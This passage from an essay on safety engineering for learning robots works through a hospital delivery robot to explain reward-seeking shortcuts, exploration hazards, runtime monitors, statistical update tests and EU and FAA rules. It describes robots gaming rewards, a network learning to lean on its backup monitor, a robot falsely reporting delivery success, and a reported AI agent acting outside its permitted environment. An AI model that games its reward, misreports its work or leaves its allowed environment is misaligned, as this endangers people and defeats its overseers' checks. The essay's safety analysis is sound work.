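This calculation assumes that learning affects only the tone, but a reward for punctual deliveries can also teach the robot to brake later. If the emergency stop then prevents only nine collisions in ten, the five robots hit someone every ten days. Engineers who tested the two safeguards separately before delivery would have had no reason to expect them to weaken together.

### The robot stops delivering

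A robot can also injure a patient without touching anyone. Suppose the hospital gave its night porters other work when the robots arrived. The robots share one network, and an update leaves them all unable to steer through the pharmacy's narrow doorway. An antibiotic due at 2 a.m. stays in the pharmacy. A nurse notices at 4 a.m. but has nobody to send for it, and the patient's infection gets worse.

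This injury happens only if the delivery is urgent, nobody notices the delay in time and there is no substitute. The hospital could prevent it with emergency stock on the ward, an alarm for late deliveries or a porter on call. It needs these precautions for conventional robots too, but learning makes another common precaution, keeping spare robots, less effective. Spares are most useful if they fail independently, but a bad update that goes to every robot stops them all on the same night. Robots that learn separately are less likely to fail together, but then the hospital has to test each one.

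Switching the robot off does not help, because that also stops deliveries. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses this problem for cars without a backup driver, whose designers have to specify what the car does in every situation, even when it cannot reach a completely safe state. A delivery robot that stops whenever its confidence is low may stop in front of a fire door. Failure can also be hard to recognise, because a failed system may keep working in a very altered way, as UNIDIR notes. If the robot delivers to the wrong ward and reports success, staff have no reason to look for the antibiotic.

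### Harmful actions that score well

Matthias's imagined robot dog learns a dangerous habit, galloping, because it saves battery power. A delivery robot could also learn a dangerous habit, even if its designers penalise collisions. Suppose it earns one point for the time it saves by passing a person at 20 cm instead of a metre, and loses 1,000 points if it hits someone. If one close pass in 10,000 ends in a collision, the penalty averages 0.1 points per pass, leaving a gain of 0.9. A robot that learns to maximise its reward perfectly will always pass close. If it passes 200 people a day, it will hit someone about every 50 days.

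The penalty for a collision would have to exceed 10,000 points to make close passes unprofitable, and even that might not be enough. After 1,000 close passes, about 90% of robots have not had a collision, so they have experienced only the gains. Penalising every pass closer than half a metre works better, because the robot meets that penalty daily. But designers have to think of each dangerous shortcut before the robot finds it.

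Bragg and Habli (2018) explain in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that overly protective rewards and penalties leave little benefit from learning, while overly liberal ones can significantly increase risk. For example, a robot with a huge penalty for coming near anyone might never enter a busy corridor.

### The arithmetic of exploration

A robot has to try an action before it can learn from experience how well that action scores. Suppose it makes 20,000 decisions a day and chooses at random in one of every 1,000, to find out whether something else works better. It then takes 20 random actions a day. If one random action in 10,000 is hazardous, such as turning towards a person, the robot makes

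20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002

hazardous trials a day, or one every 500 days. A fleet of 500 robots makes one a day.

Most hazardous trials injure nobody, because the person steps aside or the robot stops. If one in 100 causes an injury, the fleet injures someone about every 100 days. This is one of the more predictable dangers of learning, since the designer chooses how often the robots explore and can estimate the other rates in tests. The estimate will be wrong if the share of hazardous actions changes, for example when the robots move from a storage basement to a children's ward.

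Stopping exploration would remove these trials, but the robot would then learn only about actions it already takes. The braking robot can learn that way because every stop gives it a measurement, but a robot that always passes on the left cannot learn that passing on the right is safer near the lifts.

Exploring more slowly delays hazardous trials but may not reduce their expected number. Suppose the robot needs 200 random trials to learn a better way past the lifts, and one trial in 10,000 is hazardous. Learning takes ten days at 20 trials a day and 100 days at two a day, but the expected number of hazardous trials is 0.02 in both cases. If 500 robots each learn the route separately, the expected total is ten. If they pool their results, they need only 200 trials between them, which take about half an hour at 20 a day each, and the expected total stays at 0.02. Pooling works only if what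 they learn holds in every building.

### Safe exploration and what it assumes

Safe exploration methods reduce the share of hazardous trials, usually by checking each action before the robot carries it out. They require designers to know something about the dangers in advance.

Designers can sometimes mark out a safe region for a robot. *ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which software agents improve the behaviour of physical robots, restricts the robots' positions and movements to limits that still leave room for the task. A robot that crosses these limits fails the trial and resets. This suits an arm at a workbench, but a hospital corridor has no area that is always free of people.

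Other methods add a safety layer that adjusts each command to respect stated constraints. A robot beside a wall could move along it but not into it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), a physical robot with such a layer kept learning air hockey for 3,000 rounds, over about 24 hours. However, the layer slows learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on the same framework, reports that it hampers exploration, especially early in training. Having to estimate the constraints from data may hamper exploration further.

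If designers cannot write the constraints down, they can train a second network, called a safety critic, on records of past failures. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, define the risk of an action as

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …,

where cₖ is the probability that the first safety violation comes k steps later, and γ is a number below 1 that gives distant violations less weight. With γ at 0.9, an action that is certain to cause a collision three steps later has a risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73. One that causes a collision ten steps later has a risk of 0.35. If the threshold is 0.5, the system blocks any action that leads to a certain collision within six steps. A recovery policy then takes over until the robot is out of danger. The researchers train this policy beforehand on demonstrations in which people steer the robot away from trouble.

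The critic's accuracy depends on its records. If they contain walls and trolleys but no wheelchairs, it may rate a move towards a wheelchair as safe. Shithil and Liu's critic therefore also estimates how much evidence supports each rating, and the recovery policy takes over when there is too little evidence. Shithil and Liu say their method cannot guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

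In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a method that starts from a cautious fallback policy and a budget for the total cost of unsafe events in a run. Before each action, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then finishing on the fallback, and compares the sum with the budget. Ignoring the lower weight given to later costs, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6. If the estimate is 3, the robot may go ahead, but if it is 5, the fallback takes over.

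The proof holds with high probability under four assumptions. The fallback must already be safe. The robot's responses and costs must not change faster than a known rate from one situation to the next. Random disturbances must approximately follow a bell curve, and the robot's model of its surroundings must estimate its own uncertainty accurately. These assumptions are hard to meet in a hospital. The robot's stopping distance doubles within a few centimetres at the edge of a mopped patch, and a child running out of a doorway doesn't fit the assumption that disturbances are small and random.

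The guarantee also holds only on average, so a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip would allow one collision in 20 trips. A hospital robot would need limits on particular dangerous situations and a way to learn without resets between attempts, both of which Wendl and colleagues leave to future work.

### Violations on physical robots

Robots that learn to walk on real hardware often fall. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a four-legged robot learned in runs of 17 to 40 minutes and fell between 15 and 43 times per run. It learned its fastest gait in 25 minutes, with 15 falls. People had to set the robot upright after it fell.

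A heavier robot did better in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), whose method adjusts the balance between reward and penalties during learning. The 60-kilogram, four-legged robot learned to walk without falling in each of five trials, although in one it began to sway before recovering. Five trials are too few to show that falls are rare, because a robot with a 45% chance of falling in each trial would still complete all five without a fall about 5% of the time.

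In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) took a four-legged robot that could already walk in simulation and continued its training in new conditions. They deliberately started from a fragile policy and compared full retraining with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The safeguard was a recovery policy that took over when the robot tilted too far. The table gives the average number of failures, such as falls and collisions, per training run.

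| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, no safeguard | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full retraining with safeguard | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small set of added weights with safeguard | 0 | 2 |

The results favour changing little and keeping a safeguard, but they leave some doubt. Daneshmand and colleagues report 27 failures in their text but 17.5 in their table, and they claim zero failures for a method that had two. They do not state whether the failures happened on the physical robot or in a simulator. They argue that safeguards speed up learning because the robot falls less, but this conflicts with the air-hockey group's experience. In Daneshmand and colleagues' own full retraining, the robot learned at nearly the same pace with and without the safeguard.

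Robots show similar gains. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic and recovery policy on a physical arm whose tasks included pushing fragile objects. Failures that needed human help, such as breaking an object, fell by 73.1% on average. Shithil and Liu report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than other recovery methods, across two simulated tasks and one in which a physical arm plugged in a USB connector. Wendl and colleagues tested a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout learning and earned about twice the reward of its fallback policy.

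A 73.1% cut would reduce the 500 delivery robots' hazardous trials from one a day to about one every four days. But a hospital that wants fewer than one hazardous trial per million hours of operation would need to cut the original rate by a factor of more than 80.

*FAITH* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to respond to pushes by keeping its balance or falling away from boxes that marked a protected area. The paper calls its hardware tests qualitative and gives no failure counts or other statistics on safety or harm.

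### Which injuries count as evidence

UNIDIR counts falls, breakages and breaches of limits as failures, but a fall in an empty laboratory is not an accident. Showing that learning in operation leads to injury requires cases in which a person was hurt, the machine had changed its own behaviour in use, and the change contributed to the injury. The X-15 crash meets the first two conditions but, according to the 2017 analysis, not the third.

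Crashes of automated cars are more familiar, and Burton and colleagues mention the first deaths. These cars generally use neural networks that their makers trained beforehand, so most of the crashes are evidence about models that no longer learn. Burton and colleagues give an example of how such a model can still make errors. It may give an 83% probability that an object in one video frame is a pedestrian, but only 26% in the next, almost identical frame, where it gives 67% for a road sign. Injuries from an industrial arm that strikes a worker while repeating a written program do not result from learning either.

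The robot experiments do not show how many people learning machines have injured. An investigator can determine whether learning caused a particular injury only if the machine kept its earlier versions, because the investigator must test whether the version before the change would have caused the same injury. Outside robotics, the Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had acted outside its permitted environment during a training run.

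Even a complete search that found no injuries would be hard to interpret. The absence could mean that the danger is overstated, since Bragg and Habli point out that a wrong decision does not always lead to harm, and the results with safeguards show that careful designers can prevent many failures. It could also mean that few such machines have worked near people. An injury-free run of 24 hours, the length of the air-hockey experiment, would rule out only rates above about one injury every eight hours.

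Much of the evidence suggests that designers have kept people out of reach of learning systems. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which reduced a robot's falls during learning, ran only in simulation and deliberately excluded experiments that could affect bystanders. Burton and colleagues report that car makers confine machine learning to well-defined functions with limited effects on safety. According to Bragg and Habli, industry has historically avoided putting safety-critical functions into complex software that learns. In *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues find that people still make the final choice of which updates most robots adopt. In 2016, UNIDIR expected accidents from machine learning to have limited consequences because many applications were in their infancy, but it also expected this to change.

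A low number of injuries would therefore be better evidence that the present precautions work than that learning robots are safe in a public corridor.

### Injuries that learning could prevent

A frozen robot can injure people because it does not learn. Suppose a hospital buys walking frames with thin legs, and the robots' cameras miss them in one encounter out of 50. A frozen robot that meets 100 of these frames a week misses two a week, or 26 in total if the manufacturer sends out a new version after 13 weeks. Over the same period, a robot that notices its misses and halves their number each week misses about four, and exploration at the earlier rate adds only about 0.18 hazardous trials.

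This comparison assumes that the updates do not make the robot worse at anything else. If the robot learns to recognise walking frames but loses its ability to recognise crutches, the advantage may disappear. If the hospital buys no new equipment and nothing else changes, exploration still adds 0.18 hazardous trials and prevents no injuries.

Bragg and Habli argue that a learning system may reduce risk in ways its designers could not have predicted, and that excessive constraints may make a system less safe. For example, a rule that a hospital robot must never cross the middle of the corridor would prevent it from swerving around a patient who has fallen. They give no accident data to support their argument. A hospital could test it by running robots that keep learning and robots that have stopped learning in similar wards, and counting near misses in both, since injuries would be too rare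 to compare.

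## Ways to keep a learning system's behaviour within foreseeable limits

Engineers can foresee much of what a learning machine will do if they restrict when it may change, how far it may change, or what a change can affect. Some restrictions keep test results valid for longer, and others guarantee that the machine will never do a certain thing, whatever it learns. Almost all of them reduce the benefit of learning.

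### Freezing the model

The simplest restriction is to stop all updates to the system before it is deployed. The failure rate that engineers measured then applies to every deployed copy, so they can predict how often the system will fail. They can also predict exactly what it will do in any situation they can reproduce on a test track, as long as the network's arithmetic is repeatable.

Freezing a robot's behaviour preserves any faults in it. If a manufacturer froze the braking robot after its twenty stops on the dry ward, the robot would keep braking 0.65 m from people, and on a wet floor it would hit anyone who stepped out at that distance. The manufacturer has to test the robot after its last update and freeze only a version that passes.

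Aviation regulators currently rely on freezing networks before use. Under the FAA's roadmap, a "learned" network, which stays fixed in use, can be approved once, followed by the usual monitoring of aircraft in service. Before approval, its developer has to consider the whole range of conditions the network will meet during the product's life.

The roadmap contains no route to approval for learning AI. In it, the FAA warns that such a system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance, or learn something that is wrong or true only locally, and that it may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. The FAA gave work on learning AI a lower priority and expected it to stay at the earliest research stage for more than three years. It first released the roadmap in August 2024 (FAA, 2024), so that stage should last until at least the second half of 2027. The FAA thought internationally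 agreed methods for learned AI in highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years.

The March 2024 guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval "but not online learning processes", which excludes systems that learn in flight. EASA also restricted frozen networks. At first, it would not accept networks trained on labelled examples at the two highest assurance levels, which engineers reserve for equipment whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It would accept networks trained on unlabelled data only at the second-lowest level.

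In June 2026 EASA proposed a new issue of this guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning need not happen in flight, because a developer can run the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the result. The consultation closed on 12 August, and in a September paper EASA (2026) still called the new issue "proposed", so the latest final guidance is the earlier issue, which excludes learning in flight.

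Binding European rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

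A frozen machine falls behind as its surroundings change. The frozen delivery robot, for example, handled only 55% of its routes after five years. New releases can make up for this, but the FAA points out that having to assure each one limits how often a developer can issue them.

### Changes planned in advance

A manufacturer that needs a new approval for every release will release rarely, even when the current version has a known fault. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this with predetermined change control plans. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do this in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI in December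 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

A predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled medical device lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and gives a protocol for each. The protocol covers the data the manufacturer will collect, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the new version will reach users. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The FDA recommends a short list of changes that are specific enough to test. It also expects the manufacturer to state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether every device will receive the same ones.

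The delivery robot's maker could write a similar plan, although the robot is not a medical device. The plan might allow retraining to recognise new walking frames. Each new version would have to find 99% of the walking frames in a collection of pictures that the training team had never seen, and recognise crutches and wheelchairs at least as well as before. One robot would run the new version for a week before the others received it. A higher top speed would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

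Nobody can predict the new weights under such a plan, but the hospital knows which function will change and what minimum score a released version must reach on the agreed tests. It has no such assurance about functions the plan does not test. If the manufacturer left the warning tone out of the tests, retraining on walking frames could weaken it, and the new version would still pass. The method suits a robot that changes every month better than one that changes after every trip, because the manufacturer has to complete the protocol before each version is used.

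The AI Act contains a similar provision. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and again after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance from this second assessment if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

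It is unclear how precisely a provider has to determine in advance a change that depends on what the machine will meet. The maker of the braking robot could state that d will always lie between 1.2 and 1.5 m. The maker of a network with a million weights can't describe its future versions this way, and could only promise limits on their outputs or test scores. The exemption will be generous or nearly useless depending on what assessors accept, and there is no established practice yet. After a postponement in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

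In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues urged regulators to concentrate more on monitoring risk continuously and less on planning for future changes to an algorithm. The FDA distinguished locked algorithms, which always return the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which may not. Babic and colleagues argued that this distinction misses the main sources of risk, which also affect locked algorithms. The patient population or the link between a symptom and a disease may change, and an unstable algorithm may treat two nearly identical patients differently.

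All three problems can occur even in a delivery robot whose learning has been frozen, so freezing it is not a good reason for a regulator to relax. The hospital may open a children's ward, where the robot meets smaller people. Porters may stop locking the wheels of parked beds, so the same picture of a parked bed now shows an obstacle that could move. A change in the lighting may make the camera miss a wheelchair it recognised a moment before.

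But the distinction still matters for monitoring, because a failure in one frozen robot is evidence about every copy, while a failure in a robot that learns separately is much weaker evidence about the others. A regulator that follows Babic and colleagues' advice therefore needs to know which kind of robot it is monitoring.

### Hard limits

Designers can also let a machine learn but put some results out of its reach. Suppose the designer of the braking robot changes its update rule so that the braking distance d may never fall below 1.2 m, the longest stopping distance on any floor in the hospital:

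new d = the larger of 1.2 and 0.9d + 0.1x,

where x is the distance the robot needed for its latest stop. If d starts at 1.2 m, it can never be lower, whatever the robot meets. Twenty dry stops don't lower it, and neither do twenty false readings of zero from a broken sensor. On any floor where the robot needs at most 1.2 m, it starts to brake early enough for a person whom it detects at that distance or further away. The designer needs no forecast of wet floors to prove this and doesn't have to test later versions.

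The proof assumes that the brakes act immediately and that the robot sees the person in time. No value of d helps if a visitor steps out of a doorway 0.8 m ahead, so the designer also needs to limit the robot's speed near doorways. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the robot could stop within 0.8 m on a wet floor if it passed doorways at four fifths of its full speed.

On dry floors, the robot now stops 60 cm sooner than it needs to. If somebody is between 0.65 and 1.2 m ahead thirty times a day, and each unnecessary stop delays the robot by ten seconds, it loses five minutes a day. In a crowded lift lobby, where people stand a metre apart, it may not move until they leave.

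The limit also makes the learning pointless in ordinary conditions. Every stopping distance in the hospital is between 0.6 and 1.2 m, so the average 0.9d + 0.1x can never exceed 1.2 m, and d stays at 1.2 m. The designer could simply have written that number into the program. Learning still helps if something makes stops longer than the designer expected. If worn brake pads lengthen a wet stop to 1.4 m, d rises to about 1.33 m after ten such stops. The guarantee no longer holds, since the robot would hit a person at about 38% of its speed on the first such stop, but the robot becomes more cautious before a technician visits.

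The designer could recover some of the lost time by setting two limits, 0.7 m where a moisture sensor reports a dry floor and 1.2 m everywhere else. The guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

Designers can set hard limits only where they can identify the dangerous quantity. No single weight in a neural network corresponds to braking distance, so designers have to limit the network's output, for example with a governor on the motor, or limit which actions it can trigger. The delivery planner, for example, had no command for cancelling requests.

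The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes such limits compulsory. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Autonomous machines whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond their defined task and space of movement. The braking robot's original rule, which let it shorten its own safety distance, would be hard to justify under these requirements.

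### Updates that have to pass a statistical test

A limit on d is easy to write because d is one number. For machines without such a number, designers can define the unwanted behaviour and let the learning program accept an update only when data show that the behaviour will probably stay rare. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed algorithms of this kind, which they call Seldonian, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

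The user supplies a measure g of the unwanted behaviour, defined so that anything above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerated risk δ. The algorithm splits its data D into two parts. It uses one part to propose a new version and the other to calculate a cautious upper estimate of g for that version. If the estimate is zero or less, the algorithm returns the new version. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the machine keeps its old behaviour. The guarantee is

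Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is whatever the algorithm a returns after seeing the data.

Suppose the hospital tolerates at most one failed delivery in a hundred, and δ is 5%. One standard cautious estimate, Hoeffding's bound, adds

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

to the failure rate observed in n test trips. If the new version fails on 0.2% of 10,000 trips, the estimate is 0.2% + 1.22%, or 1.42%, and the algorithm rejects the update. With the same failure rate over 25,000 trips, the estimate is 0.97%, and the algorithm accepts it. Hoeffding's bound needs this many trips because it makes very few assumptions about the data. An exact calculation for results that are simply pass or fail would accept the update after 1,000 trips with two failures, since it puts the upper estimate at 0.63%.

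Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on predicting students' grades without favouring men or women, and on adjusting insulin doses for simulated people with diabetes. In the insulin test, the program could change a person's dosing rule only if the data gave enough statistical confidence that dangerously low blood sugar would not become more common.

The program has to estimate how a new version will behave before that version has driven anywhere. It can use the old version's records if the old version chose its actions partly at random. If the old version waited at a blocked door 10% of the time and the new one would wait 20% of the time, each recorded wait counts double. But the records contain no information about actions the old version never tried, so the robot still has to explore.

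The tolerated risk, δ, also applies to each test separately. A robot that updates weekly is tested 52 times a year. If every proposed update were bad, it could accept up to 2.6 of them a year on average at a δ of 5%. To hold the chance of accepting any bad update in a year to 5%, each test needs a δ of about 0.1%. With Hoeffding's bound, that takes about 2.3 times as many trips per test.

A Seldonian test gives the hospital a statistical prediction about the learning process itself, which is what the FAA wants for learning AI. The test works only while the data resemble the conditions the robot will meet. Twenty-five thousand stops on a dry ward would lead the program to accept a braking distance of 0.65 m, which could be too short on a wet floor. Statistical tests can therefore complement hard limits but not replace them.

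### A runtime monitor with a simple backup

A hospital could also let the learning network drive freely, and take control away from it just before something dangerous can happen. Lui Sha described this arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple one that engineers can verify completely is always ready to take over, and a monitor switches between them. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup that uses the simpler control laws of the older 747.

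The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. For the delivery robot, the backup might do nothing but brake in a straight line. Suppose the robot is driving at speed v, a person is s metres ahead, the brakes slow the robot by a metres per second every second, and t seconds pass between a sensor reading and the start of braking. The monitor hands over when

s ≤ v × t + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 1 m/s on a wet floor, a is about 0.42 m/s², so the braking distance is about 1.2 m. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot covers another 0.2 m, so the monitor has to hand over at 1.4 m, and a hard limit of 1.2 m on d would be slightly too short.

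The condition does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a new network, one that has learned for three years, and one that has lost its plasticity. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup before delivery, and the results stay valid because neither learns. If the monitor handles 30,000 staged emergencies without a miss, the usual zero-failure calculation supports a claim that it misses fewer than one in 10,000.

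Learning can still change how often the monitor has to intervene. If a network makes one dangerous move every 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one in 10,000 such moves, a dangerous event occurs on average every 10 million hours. If the network starts making one dangerous move every hour, the interval falls to 10,000 hours, even though the monitor is no less reliable. Engineers should therefore count the interventions, because a rising count can reveal, before anyone is hurt, that the network is getting worse.

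The network may get worse because it has a backup. Suppose it learns from every trip, including those on which the monitor stepped in. If it drives fast towards people and the backup stops the robot before anyone is hurt, the trip still earns a good score for punctuality, and the network learns to drive that way. Designers can avoid this by penalising each intervention.

The condition also fails when its numbers are wrong. If spilled oil halves a, the braking distance doubles to 2.4 m, and a handover at 1.4 m comes too late. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network will miss the same glass door, so the monitor needs a different kind of sensor. The condition also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 3.9 m in the 2.6 seconds the robot needs to react and stop, so the robot would have to start braking when the person was 5.3 m away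 to be at rest before they met. A robot that did this for everyone who came towards it would hardly move during visiting hours. The hospital has to decide whether to rely on people stepping aside, although it can't prove that they will.

Braking is not always a safe backup. The robot may stop in front of a fire door, and an aircraft cannot simply stop, so its backup has to keep it flying. A monitor also detects only the hazard it was designed for, so this one would miss a faded warning tone or a late antibiotic.

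The FAA lists monitors of this kind, which it calls runtime assurance, as a research topic for learned AI, and it asks some of the same questions. It asks how its engineers can be confident that the backup is safe, and why a designer whose backup guarantees safe behaviour doesn't use it all the time. The hospital robot can't use its backup all the time because the backup only brakes, so the robot would make no deliveries.

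### Watching, retesting and restoring an earlier version

Hospitals can also accept that a robot will change in ways nobody foresaw, and try to notice quickly. Suppose a robot normally fails to complete two deliveries in a thousand, and the hospital checks each batch of a thousand and raises an alarm at six or more failures. If nothing changes, chance will cause a false alarm about once in sixty batches. If an update triples the failure rate, each batch has a 55% chance of setting off the alarm, so the hospital needs about 1,800 deliveries on average to notice. One robot making 40 deliveries a day takes 45 days to reach that number. Twenty robots that share one version take just over two days, but if they learn separately, each takes 45 days.

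Counting injuries is too slow a way to detect a failing safeguard when injuries are rare. If a hospital relied on collisions to show that a robot's warning tone had faded, it would need several injuries to be sure of the change. A microphone at the robot's dock could measure the tone every night. The hospital has to know beforehand which safeguards are worth measuring, so it depends on the same list of hazards that engineers draw up for a conventional machine.

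Retesting each new version against a fixed set of cases finds many faults before the robot goes back to work, including losses in functions the robot seldom uses in its daily work. However, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as more versions are tested on the same set. If an automatic system proposes twenty versions that are all too dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The manufacturer therefore needs fresh test cases from time to time, and should count how many versions it has tried.

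When an alarm sounds, engineers can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Storage is no obstacle, since a network with 10 million one-byte weights takes 10 megabytes and a year of nightly copies fills less than 4 gigabytes. Each copy has to include everything that learning has changed, such as notes and tools as well as weights. The Machinery Regulation helps by requiring a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, kept for five years after each upload.

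Restoring an earlier version of a hospital robot's software makes its rules predictable again, but that version won't have been trained on any wing the hospital has opened since. Restoring it also removes the good updates along with the bad one, unless the engineers can tell which update caused the problem.

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also counter any such feedback loops that remain. For a robot that has stopped using a corridor after one blockage, suitable measures would be to send it back there occasionally and to pool its records with those of other robots.

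This duty doesn't cover every problem that learning can cause. No feedback loop is involved when a robot's braking distance shrinks on dry floors, because its braking doesn't make the floor drier, or when a warning tone fades from lack of practice. More general requirements set the maker's duties in these cases. Article 15(4) also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which backups can help to achieve, and Article 15(1) requires them to perform consistently throughout their lives. In aviation, EASA advises national authorities to ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

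### Outside assessment

A manufacturer that chooses the limits, writes the tests and reads the results may overlook the same hazard at every step. An outside assessor may notice that the moisture sensor is unreliable or that nobody tested the tone, but cannot make the machine more predictable. Outside assessment takes time and money, and a certificate normally covers only the version examined. If the machine keeps changing, the assessor also has to examine the learning rule and the limits on it.

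Under the Machinery Regulation, most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some products must be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. These include safety components, and systems built into machinery, "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and readers disagree about whether the phrase covers a frozen network.

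On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it keeps changing in use, which is what the words normally suggest. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of such behaviour after sale, and a frozen network has no such evolution. The drafting history supports this reading too. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered software with safety functions "including AI systems", and the legislators replaced this with the present, more specific phrase.

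Supporters of the wide reading reply that a trained network's behaviour evolved during training, without anyone writing it. The Regulation's preamble justifies outside assessment by features such as dependence on data and opacity, which a frozen network also has. The word "partially" could also cover systems that learn for only part of their lives. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the wide one fits the reasons for the rule better, since a frozen network that fails to detect a wheelchair is as dangerous as one that learned to ignore it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question finally, and until it does, a cautious manufacturer may pay for an assessment that turns out to be unnecessary.

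Both readings depend on whether the learned part ensures a safety function, meaning a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. If the network only steers and a separate fixed circuit stops the robot, the network arguably ensures no safety function, so the rule gives manufacturers a reason to adopt the Simplex design. The warning tone protects people, so a manufacturer that lets the robot learn the tone's volume should expect to need a notified body.

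### Liability for what a machine learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a financial reason to use these methods. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a product's ability to keep learning counts in judging whether it is defective. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product, but not if it comes from software or updates within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability just by freezing a robot and then neglecting it. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the manufacturer usually holds the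 records of what a robot had learned, and if it fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. Manufacturers can still argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state concerned has excluded that defence. That argument would fail for the braking robot, because a few lines of algebra are enough to show that its rule can lower the braking distance too far.
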